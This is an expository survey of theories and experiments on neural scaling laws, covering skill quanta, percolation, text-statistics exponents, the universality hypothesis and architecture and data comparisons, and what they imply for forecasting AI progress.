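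### Learning one skill at a time

Both of these accounts treat learning as gradual refinement. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and still gets a smooth curve.

They call these indivisible skills quanta. One might be knowledge of a particular fact, and another a procedure for adding numbers. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the kth most common skill comes up in a share of predictions proportional to k^−(1+a). For simplicity, suppose that each prediction depends on at most one skill, and that having the skill always lowers the loss by the same amount. A model with the n commonest skills then falls short only on predictions that require one of the others. Their total share is again the sum of k^−(1+a) over every k above n, so

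L(n) − E ∝ n^−a

At a = 0.3, having ten times as many skills roughly halves the reducible loss (10^−0.3 ≈ 0.501), and having a hundred times as many cuts it to about a quarter.

The curve is smooth because there are many skills. Learning the nth skill removes about a/n of the remaining loss, so at a = 0.3 the tenth skill removes about 3% of it and the ten-thousandth about 0.003%.

Relating skills to parameters and data takes two more assumptions. If every skill occupies the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the parameter exponent is a. If a network needs some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it, n grows only as D^(1/(1+a)), because each further skill is rarer than the last. The data exponent is then a/(1+a), which is always smaller than a. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* fits this fairly well. Its parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data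 exponent of 0.25, and the fitted value is 0.28. Kaplan's 2020 fit contradicts the prediction, because its data exponent (about 1/11) is larger than its parameter exponent (about 1/13).

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training several times on the same text. Extra passes can't supply rare skills that the text doesn't contain, so how much a larger network helps depends on how much distinct text there is.

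According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts parameter exponents accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The model also fails if skill frequencies fall only as 1/k, because a is then zero and it predicts no power law in parameters, which clearly disagrees with experiment. Word frequencies fall roughly as 1/k (Zipf's law), so for the model to work, skill frequencies must fall somewhat faster than word frequencies.

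Skills may follow a power law because much of the world is hierarchical. Suppose every topic divides into ten subtopics, each of those into ten more, and so on, and each level as a whole matters half as much as the level above. Each item is then a twentieth as important as its parent, because ten times as many items share half the importance. This gives a power law with a = log 2/log 10 = 0.30, the value in the example above. If every level mattered equally, a would be zero, and if the top few levels accounted for nearly everything, a would be large and a network would soon have little left to learn.

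Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles to check the mechanism. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd or an even number. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law (a = 0.4). The loss on each puzzle stayed flat until the network or the dataset reached some size, then dropped, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, in line with the predicted power law.

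Michaud and colleagues got messier results on real text, where they measured the loss of the Pythia models, open language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters. The losses of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model's loss did not fit it. On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size. On most, it improved at several sizes, which they attribute to tokens that depend on more than one skill. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any gradual improvement could be the sum of many small skills. They also sorted tokens automatically into candidate skills, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills match the measured exponent.

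Architecture can still affect the slope in a theory of this kind. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) derive similar laws but let the number of learned patterns grow as N raised to an efficiency factor between 0 and 1, which depends on the architecture. This factor multiplies the parameter exponent but doesn't affect the data exponent, which depends on the data alone. With a = 0.3 and an efficiency of 1, halving the reducible loss takes ten times as many parameters. With an efficiency of 0.5, it takes a hundred times as many. So the data set an upper limit on the parameter exponent, and the architecture determines how close a network gets to it.

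### Data that would give a different curve

The same derivation works for any list of frequencies, including one that doesn't follow a power law. Suppose each skill is 1% rarer than the one before. The share of predictions that need a skill beyond the nth is then 0.99^n, and the loss falls exponentially with the number of skills.

Or suppose that a domain has only two skills, each responsible for half of the reducible loss. One takes up 50 units of a network's capacity and the other takes up 5,000, compared with one unit for an ordinary skill. The loss drops when the network is big enough for the smaller skill, stays flat while the network grows a hundredfold, and then drops again. The table compares the three cases, with the reducible loss at a capacity of 10 units set to 100%.

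| Capacity (units) | Power-law frequencies, a = 0.3 | Exponential frequencies | Two large skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.005% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 13% | practically 0% | 0% |

Someone with measurements at only 10 and 100 units could hardly tell these domains apart, but a hundredfold later they have nothing in common.

Zou and colleagues dismiss the case where skill frequencies fall exponentially because learning would finish almost at once, which doesn't happen in practice. The result is less extreme if the limit is data rather than capacity. Rarer skills add exponentially less to the loss but need exponentially more examples to learn. Together, these effects make the loss fall roughly as 1/D, where D is the number of examples. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, even though the skill frequencies don't follow a power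 law. An exponent as small as 0.28 would be hard to get this way.

The case of two large skills matters more for takeoff. During the flat stretch, a laboratory could make its network a hundred times larger without reducing the loss, and the next increase would eliminate all the remaining loss. This could happen in a domain where success depends on a few big steps, each worthless until it is complete. But the skills must be few and require very different network sizes, because many skills with assorted requirements would average out to a smooth curve. A general training set already averages over many such skills. If a domain made up 1% of the data, its loss could suddenly halve while the total loss fell by about half a percent.

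### Why would so many kinds of data have a long tail?

The theories so far mostly assume a power law or a manifold without explaining why such different kinds of data would have one. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive both from a single model based on percolation theory, the study of how randomly placed pieces join up. Filling in a few squares of a large grid at random produces small islands. Once the share of filled squares passes a critical threshold, one island stretches across the whole grid.

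In Brill's model, the points of the grid are possible inputs, and two neighbouring points connect if the same rule gives the right answer for both. A language model needs different rules for writing a sonnet and for writing Python code, so requests for the two would belong to separate clusters. Brill treats the pattern of connections as random, on the grounds that a general-purpose system receives its inputs in a format unrelated to the task.

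At the threshold, the cluster sizes follow a power law. Each cluster corresponds to one of Michaud's skills, and the largest are worth learning first. Above the threshold, one giant cluster dominates, and the task becomes approximating a single function on a single manifold, as in Sharma and Kaplan's account.

Percolation theory also predicts values for the exponents. In six or more dimensions, the kth largest cluster at the threshold has a size proportional to k^−2, so a = 1. With ReLU networks, this gives an exponent of about 1 for model size and 1/2 for data. Both are well above the 0.34 and 0.28 in Hoffmann's fit. Brill measures model size in effective degrees of freedom and leaves open how to convert these to parameters. A suitable conversion might close the gap in the model size exponent, but not the one in the data exponent. Text may instead lie above the threshold, where the dimension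 of the giant cluster matters.

Brill tested the formulas only on toy datasets from percolation simulations, so the model is better seen as a proposal for how the skills and the manifold could have a common origin. The model also assumes random connections, which limits how well it applies to other domains. If people have chosen an input format to suit a narrow task, the connections are not random, and the theory gives less reason to expect a power law.

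### Predicting the exponent from text

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists at least three distinct explanations for this kind of scaling and describes the causes as poorly understood. One way to make progress is to predict an exponent from the text itself. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026, ICML), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues say they are the first to do this for modern language models. They predict how loss falls with the amount of training text when neither model size nor compute is the limit, using two properties of the text, γ and β, which are unrelated to the γ and β in earlier formulas.

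β describes how quickly the connection between tokens fades with distance. The word "Paris" makes "France" more likely in the next few words, and perhaps very slightly more likely fifty words later. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the strongest correlations between tokens n places apart, and found that they weaken roughly as n^−β.

γ describes how much a longer context helps. Even a perfect predictor would make some error if it had only the last n tokens to go on, and this unavoidable error is called the conditional entropy, H_n. It falls towards a final value as n grows, and the gap shrinks as n^−γ.

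In a training set of P tokens, chance produces correlations of about 1/√P. A network can use the real correlation at distance n, which is proportional to n^−β, only if it is larger than that, so the longest usable context, n\*, grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the network makes nearly the best use of those n\* tokens, its reducible loss is proportional to n\*^−γ, or P^(−γ/(2β)). The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β), with no free parameter. At β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, for example, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and lowers the reducible loss by about 35%.

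They tested the formula on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. The table gives two 95% confidence intervals for each measured exponent, the first from the five smallest training sets and the second from all the training sets in the fit.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
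| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all training sets in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 sets) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 sets) |

The prediction agrees well with the measurements, especially for a formula with no adjustable parameters. On TinyStories, the agreement weakens as larger training sets are included in the fit, until only the top of the measured range overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this kind of breakdown once the usable context approaches the longest context the network can process.

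They also looked at the loss for each context length separately. These curves differ, but the theory predicts that dividing P by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ will make them coincide, and this largely works. The exception is a LLaMA-style transformer on TinyStories, whose curves coincide best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. This discrepancy is unexplained, though the transformer's overall exponent still fits the prediction.

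Cagnetta and colleagues tested the exponent only on transformers. They trained GPT-2-style models, with two ways of encoding a token's position, on both datasets, and the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories alone. They used Mamba, which is not a transformer, and infini-gram, which predicts from counts of matching token sequences, only to check γ. They needed that check because text has far too many possible contexts to count, so they estimated γ from the losses of well-trained networks, including the kind whose scaling they wanted to predict. Mamba and infini-gram gave matching curves, which makes that overlap less worrying.

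The formula holds only if the network learns quickly within its usable context. If its excess errors there fall as P^−δ, the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The text alone sets the exponent when δ is larger, but a slower learner has exponent δ, which depends on the network. The GPT-2-style model on TinyStories learned fast enough at every context length the researchers checked, up to 12 tokens. They expect shallow networks and simple counting methods to learn too slowly and to have much worse exponents.

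This makes the claim that architecture hardly matters more exact. Architectures that learn fast enough would share an exponent on any given dataset and differ only in their coefficients, though perhaps by a lot. But the text may not set a hard limit. On a toy language with a hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, which reuse the same pattern detector at every position, can beat the transformers that obey the formula. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that some undiscovered combination of architecture and training might have a steeper exponent on real text as well. Ord imagines someone running this sort of method on data centres built for today's methods.

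It is uncertain how far the result extends. In the experiments, the usable context was a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention experiments in which scaling laws arose from data with no explicit power law, so the statistics of text may not be the only source. In WikiText, the decay of correlations changes slope at a distance of about 32 tokens, and they fitted β only to the part before the change. If the theory is right, the loss curve should also change slope once there is enough data for the model to use correlations over longer distances. Researchers could then predict this bend from the text, unlike the bend in Sharma and Kaplan's pancake.

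The predicted exponents also differ between the two datasets. Halving the reducible loss would take about 42 times as much text on TinyStories and about 136 times as much on WikiText. Both datasets are English prose and give smooth curves with the same kind of network, but a forecast for WikiText based on the TinyStories slope would be far too optimistic.

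## Could the training method, not the data, fix the exponents?

Most of these theories start from data that already contain a power law, such as skills whose frequencies have a long tail. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained transformers on data without a power law, and the loss still followed one (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026).

### Power laws from a random graph

The model has to predict the next step of a random walk on an Erdős–Rényi graph, a network with links between randomly chosen pairs of points. This one has 8,192 points and about 53,000 links. Each point is a token, and at each one the walk follows one of the available links with equal probability. A typical point has about 13 links, no token is much more common than the rest, and the influence of earlier tokens on later ones fades exponentially.

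Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of various widths on these walks. The reducible loss fell as a power law with a mean exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fit worse, with average squared errors about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data.

The power law in data is less surprising given that simple counting also produces one. A program that counts how often each town follows each other town has an excess loss proportional to 1/D after D steps, because sampling error shrinks at that rate. But this gives an exponent of 1 instead of 0.75, and it doesn't explain the power law in model size. If each road were a skill, all the skills would be about equally common, and the quantization model would predict that loss falls in a straight line to its floor. Barkeshli and colleagues have no full explanation either. They suggest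 that training may find good solutions more easily in larger networks, or that power laws may develop inside the network.

They also tried a graph in which a few towns have very many roads, so the data do contain power laws. The results were similar, and the power law in model size fitted somewhat worse.

### From word pairs to web text

They then simplified real language in stages. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it. Two intermediate datasets came from one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on web text. The table shows the mean exponents for two-layer transformers trained with the same settings on each kind of text. Entropy is a rough estimate of the irreducible loss, so a lower value means more predictable text.

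| Training text | Entropy (nats) | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Halving the part of the loss due to model size takes about twice as many parameters on bigram text and four times as many on web text. The training settings were the same, so this difference must come from the data. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data don't contain one, but the data do affect the slope.

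Most of the change happens between bigram text and the one-layer transformer's text. Under matched settings, the last two rows have nearly the same size exponent, although Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady decline all the way to natural language. They got a lower exponent for web text, 0.35, when they used a different rule for setting the initial weights and learning rates as the network widens. So the training method seems to affect the exponent too, although that experiment also used longer passages and larger batches.

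### How reliable are fitted exponents?

Many published exponents are too low because the fits left out the irreducible loss. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7 nats and an eightfold increase in parameters halves the reducible loss from 1 nat to 0.5. The true exponent is 1/3. But the total loss falls only from 2.7 to 2.2, and a power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.10.

Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia losses that Michaud and colleagues had used. Including the irreducible loss in the fit nearly doubled the exponent and cut the squared error by almost a factor of ten. They warn that leaving it out can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. Kaplan's 2020 exponents have the same problem, so comparing them with later ones is risky.

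Even with a floor, the fitted exponents vary. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate data curve for each model size in Hoffmann's experiments, most of the exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6, and they depended on which range of points went into the fit. These curves fitted much better than Hoffmann's single formula, as expected with so many more adjustable constants.

Small models may do badly because they are hard to train, even if they could represent a better solution. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that perfect tuning at every size might therefore remove the power law in model size. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) call the structure of the data a leading explanation of scaling laws. But they warn that the exponents may not be universal and that even the power-law form may be an artefact of overly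 constrained fits.

### The universality hypothesis

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes that the exponents of current language models are fixed, and that changes to the data or the details of the architecture affect only the coefficients. The term "universality" comes from physics, where very different systems can share the same exponents. The hypothesis combines three mechanisms, which limit training time, width and depth.

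The training-time mechanism comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so a confident prediction needs widely spread scores. When the right answers are sharply defined, most of the remaining loss comes from near-ties, where the top two scores are within about one unit of each other. If the typical spread of the scores is s, the share of predictions that are near-ties is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss.

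Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s². So s grows as the cube root of training time, and the loss falls as the inverse cube root:

ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is the number of training steps, weighted by the learning rate. The argument doesn't use the frequencies of skills or words.

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in one-layer networks. The exponent approached one third when the answers were sharply defined, but the loss fell almost exponentially when the probabilities were nearly uniform. The one-third law holds only while the scores are well spread but still far from their final values. Real text seems predictable enough for the law to apply. In the Pythia models, however, the loss kept following the law even after s stopped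 growing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weights changing direction, which their solvable model doesn't cover.

A transformer's width, m, is how many numbers it uses to represent each token internally. A model with a few thousand dimensions has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, so the directions that represent them overlap, which researchers call superposition. When many directions share m dimensions, their average squared overlap, or interference, is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

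Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a toy network in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* and found that its loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the network's width, for several distributions of feature frequencies. When they suppressed superposition, only power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss, as the data-based theories predict. Even with superposition, the exponent rose above 1 when frequencies fell faster than about i^−1.5, where i is the feature's rank. Token frequencies fall more slowly than that, roughly as 1/i. In four families of open models, they measured a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

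The third mechanism concerns depth, the number of layers ℓ. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that most layers make similar small corrections instead of building on one another in distinct stages. Averaging ℓ independent errors makes the mean squared error fall as 1/ℓ, just as averaging repeated measurements does. If the layers instead followed a smooth process in small steps, the error would fall as 1/ℓ³, but measurements fit 1/ℓ better.

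A large transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. The best shape keeps m and ℓ in a fixed ratio, so both grow as N^(1/3), and the loss due to model size falls as N^(−1/3). Pretraining normally uses new text at each step, so training time is roughly proportional to D, and the loss due to limited training falls as D^(−1/3). With α = β = 1/3, the compute exponent αβ/(α+β) is 1/6. Halving the reducible loss then takes 64 times as much compute, compared with 91 times under Hoffmann's fit.

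### How well does it fit?

Liu and Gore tested the hypothesis on Pythia, on Hoffmann's Chinchilla experiments and on Farseer, another family of language models. Their main fits hold the exponents at the predicted values, but they also report fits in which the exponents can vary.

| Exponent | Predicted | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time or data | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
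| Width | 1 | – | 0.87 ± 0.06 | – |
| Depth | 1 | – | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – |
| Parameters | 0.33 | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The values are close to the predictions, but Farseer's parameter exponent is about three standard errors too low, and Chinchilla's width exponent about two. Liu and Gore also excluded 10 of the 245 Chinchilla points and 80 of the 404 Farseer points because those models had not trained enough to follow the law. The exponents depend on which points are included. Liu's earlier fit to the roughly 200 Chinchilla points with the lowest loss gave a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01 instead of 0.34 ± 0.01, so the real uncertainty must be larger than either error bar.

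The test of the one-sixth exponent is weaker because Liu and Gore fixed the exponent in advance and used a formula that already assumed one-third exponents to find the best model for each compute budget. They acknowledge that their hypothesis needs more verification and that Pythia's narrow range of model sizes makes its results on width and depth less conclusive.

Even if the exponents stay the same, the coefficients greatly affect how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss. Liu and Gore's compute coefficient is about twice as large for Pythia as for Farseer. With an exponent of one sixth, Pythia would need roughly 60 times as much compute as Farseer to reach the same reducible loss, although the two families' losses come from different test texts.

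### What happens when the dataset changes?

The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts that the data exponent will rise from 0.141 to 0.185 if a laboratory switches from WikiText to TinyStories but keeps its training method. Liu and Gore predict an exponent of one third for both datasets once training has gone far enough, and expect only the heights of the curves to differ.

Experiments on artificial data conflict. When Zou and colleagues made rare patterns rarer, the loss fell more steeply with the amount of data, as their theory predicts. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the softmax mechanism, also tried data with power-law structure, but the exponent for their toy network stayed at one-third.

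Cagnetta's measurements on real text support different exponents, but clearly only for the five smallest training sets. Both exponents are well below one third. Liu and Gore suggest that these results describe an early stage of training, before the model's predictions become sharp enough for the softmax mechanism to dominate.

That is possible, but if both limits operated together and their errors added, the error with the smaller exponent would eventually dominate. Liu and Gore's explanation works only if the early limit disappears altogether. On TinyStories, the measured slope became shallower with more text, not steeper, though the model's limited context may explain that. The two theories may also describe different quantities. Cagnetta's exponent describes how the best achievable loss falls with the amount of text, while Liu and Gore's describes how loss falls with the amount of training.

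Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer can't settle the question, because they all used broad mixtures of text. If the data fix the exponents, we would also expect theirs to be similar.

The experiments of Barkeshli and colleagues are more informative because they changed the text but kept the training method the same. They increased model size only by widening the networks, so Liu and Gore's one-third prediction for parameters doesn't apply directly. Still, a fixed width exponent should have given the same size exponent for every kind of text, but the size exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.50. Even if bigram text is too unpredictable for Liu and Gore's softmax mechanism, that wouldn't explain the change, because their width law relies on superposition instead.

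The random graph is another difficult case. Choosing among about 13 towns out of 8,192 is a fairly sharp prediction, with an entropy of about 2.6 nats, yet the data exponent was 0.75. This may be because there are no near-ties. Each town either has a road to another or doesn't, so the error from wrong answers could shrink as e^(−s) instead of 1/s. The same derivation then gives an exponent of 1. If so, even the training-time exponent can depend on how clearly the data separate right answers from wrong ones.

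The claim that the exponents are universal across all kinds of data therefore looks too strong. It could still hold among datasets about as complex as ordinary text, since the size exponent hardly changed over the last three rows of Barkeshli's table.

### What this means for takeoff

If Liu and Gore are right, the critic in the thread under Kosoy's review was wrong to expect that a smooth curve on text wouldn't carry over to other data. Any domain in which a transformer learns in the same way, with sharp enough targets, would have a power law with the same exponent, so researchers would only have to measure its coefficient and irreducible loss.

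Running out of text would also matter less. Liu and Gore argue that pretraining is limited by the number of training steps, so once a dataset is large and varied enough, developers could keep lowering the loss by reusing it.

A new method could still cause a jump. Liu speculates that making layers build on one another could raise the compute exponent from 1/6 to 1/5. Narrowing the choice to a small group of likely tokens before predicting the exact one might raise it to 1/3, and the two together might raise it to 1/2. Halving the reducible loss would then take 4 times as much compute instead of 64 times. If compute grew fivefold a year, reaching that amount would take about ten months instead of two and a half years. Nobody has demonstrated any of this, and Liu describes it as the most optimistic case.

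A new training method could make the loss drop suddenly without changing the exponent. With an exponent of one sixth, a method that halved the coefficient would lower the loss as much as using 64 times the compute. On the same assumption about growth in compute, the loss would drop at once by as much as it would otherwise drop in about two and a half years.

If the data determine the exponents, we have no such assurance about new domains. Barkeshli and colleagues' evidence falls between these positions. They found power laws in next-token prediction even on a random graph, so smoothness probably extends further than the critic expected. But making a network a hundred times larger would leave about 10% of the size-related loss on web text and only about 1% on bigram text, so a forecaster can't assume that progress in a new domain will be as slow as it is on web text.

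## What happens to the curve when the architecture or the data is changed?

The theories differ on what determines the slope of the loss curve. Experimenters can test this by changing either the network or the text and keeping the other fixed. They have done both since 2017, mostly with small models.

### New networks on the same data

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu ran a large comparison across four domains in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), about two years before Kaplan's paper. They trained networks on larger and larger subsets of a dataset and looked for the best network size for each one. In all four domains, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data, but the exponents differed widely.

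| Task | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 39,000x |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | about 1,600x |
| German-to-English translation | 0.128 | about 220x |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | about 10x |
| Image classification | 0.309 | about 9x |

These fits have no term for irreducible loss, so the language exponents are probably too low. The tasks also use different measures of error, which can change the exponent considerably. On images, the same networks have an exponent of 0.31 when only their first guess counts and 0.49 when any of their top five guesses can be correct.

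Changing the network hardly changed the slope within a domain. LSTMs with two and four layers and a recurrent highway network all had word-prediction exponents within about 1% of 0.066. Two speech systems also shared an exponent. Switching the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) lowered the character-prediction curve by about 5% and left its slope almost unchanged. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better models shift the curve without changing its slope, so researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones.

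But their networks were closely related. All the language models processed text step by step, as an LSTM does, and both speech systems contained LSTM layers. The transformer was only a few months old and wasn't included.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, tested more varied designs. They trained over 100 models of ten types, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text. The ordinary transformer had the best slope, although other designs often beat it at a particular size. For example, the smallest Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the smallest ordinary transformer (2.45 against 2.47), but the largest had a higher loss than its ordinary counterpart (1.55 against 1.49).

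Some designs scaled badly. The Performer replaces the transformer's attention, the step that compares each token with the others, with a cheaper approximation. Growing from about 220 million to 740 million parameters cut the Performer's loss by 2.7% and the transformer's by 8.4%. Irreducible loss can't explain this difference, because the Performer started with a higher loss and so had more room to improve. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, got worse at language tasks as it grew. Tay and colleagues trained models of all sizes for the same number of steps, so these are not the best curves each design could achieve. Still, the differences are too large to call architecture irrelevant.

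More recent designs look closer together. Mamba keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token. In the thread under Kosoy's review, the gradualist cited a sixfold range from a plot in the Mamba paper, which compares Mamba with two transformer recipes (those of GPT-3 and LLaMA) and two alternatives, Hyena and RWKV. The curves rarely cross. At Hoffmann's exponent, six times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by about 24%, and compute growing fivefold a year increases sixfold in about 13 months. The gradualist admitted that selection probably explains most of the agreement between the curves, and left open whether the gaps change above about 10^20 FLOP.

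Changing the architecture or data seems to affect a power law's exponents more than its form. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) tracks networks during training and finds the same set of laws across architectures and datasets, but with exponents that depend on these details.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

The best evidence that architecture can change the slope on ordinary text comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with the same tokenizer and tuned the learning rate for each. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law in compute to the remaining loss. One transformer used modern components, and another used components typical of 2017.

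| Design | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000x |
| Transformer, 2017-style | 0.089 | about 2,400x |
| Transformer, modern | 0.093 | about 1,700x |

The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because their power laws have different exponents. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. According to the fits, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the advantage by about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. They estimate that even an early transformer would have had an advantage of 352 times at 2023 levels.

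Later refinements look much more like the fixed multipliers the gradualist described. Four changes to the transformer since 2017, including a new way of encoding each token's position, together saved only a quarter of the compute and left the slope almost the same. The savings measured for each change separately would have combined to cut compute by a factor of 3.55, so adding up separate improvements exaggerates the total. Changing the optimizer didn't alter the slope either.

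The LSTM result needs some caution because none of the models had more than 29 million parameters and the largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain from all sources between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360 times. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter smaller or larger, that total could be anywhere from about 485 to 36,000 times. They acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Their LSTM passed its error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use all 128 in a passage, which may have held the LSTM back.

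Kaplan's team found nearly equal exponents for transformers and LSTMs, but they compared them by parameter count, and a network that uses its parameters efficiently can still waste compute. An earlier study of acoustic models by Droppo and Elibol, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. The change in slope is therefore probably real, but nobody knows how large it would be in a modern training run.

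An efficiency gain can also grow with scale when the architecture stays the same. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules for dividing compute between parameters and text give similar results for small runs, so anyone who had tested them only on small runs would have seen little reason to switch. The results diverge as runs get larger. Gundlach calculates that, at 2023 compute levels, Hoffmann's rule reached a given loss with 3.7 times less compute than Kaplan's.

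Mixture-of-experts models may be another case. They contain many subnetworks, or experts, and use only a few for each token, so they can gain parameters without a matching rise in compute. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a fixed saving of about twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found larger savings, of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20. Both studies found that the saving grows with compute, but their estimates of its size conflict, since the larger figure is for the smaller amount of compute. Hybrids, which combine attention with layers like Mamba's, also seem to improve on the plain transformer, and even defenders of the view that data shape the curve accept this.

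If efficiency gains grow with scale, some apparent progress in algorithms is really growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers, assumed to be a fixed twofold saving, stays the same because the series introduces no new algorithms.

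This affects the forecast of what would happen if compute stopped growing. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's results, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months as compute actually grew. Doubling every 13 months is a gain of about 1.9 times a year, which would cut the reducible loss by about 9% a year at Hoffmann's exponent, compared with 16% for the usual estimate of a threefold yearly gain. Even 9% may be too high, because most of the gain at constant compute came from the single switch to transformers. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether automated research could speed up AI without more chips.

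### New data for the same network

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, kept the network and varied the text. They trained 88 transformers on each of six datasets, with between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and then paired models of the same size that had seen the same number of tokens. The losses on any two datasets followed a simple rule:

L₁ − E₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ

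Here L₀ and L₁ are the two models' losses, each on its own kind of text, and E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses. K captures the difference in height between the two curves, and κ is the ratio of their exponents, so the slopes are identical if κ is 1.

Across all the pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, and K from 0.55 to 1.72. The next table shows four of the datasets, with compute exponents calculated from the fitted α and β.

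| Dataset | Irreducible loss (nats) | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web text) | 2.17 | 0.215 | 25x |
| SlimPajama (mixed text) | 1.97 | 0.207 | 28x |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 1.32 | 0.227 | 21x |
| StarCoder (code) | 0.85 | 0.230 | 20x |

Switching from mixed text to pure code lowers the loss floor by more than a nat but changes the exponent by only about a tenth, whereas switching from LSTMs to transformers raised the exponent by 39% in Gundlach's experiments. This is evidence against the idea that the data alone determine the exponent, at least among large collections of human writing. It fits better with Liu and Gore's claim that different texts share an exponent, although the fitted values of α and β here (0.40 to 0.47) are well above their predicted one third.

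Comparing exponents from different studies can be misleading, though. For transformers on broadly similar web text, the compute exponent is 0.093 in Gundlach's experiments, 0.154 in Hoffmann's fit and about 0.215 here. Halving the reducible loss would take 1,700, 91 or 25 times as much compute, respectively. The studies use different tokenizers, datasets, model sizes and fitting methods, and together these differences evidently change the exponent more than switching from English to code does within one study.

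Within one study, the regularity is useful for forecasting. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used their rule to predict the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest runs used to fit it, and it predicted them well. Training as few as eight models on a new dataset was enough to translate an existing scaling law to that dataset. The best model size for a given compute budget was about the same on all six datasets.

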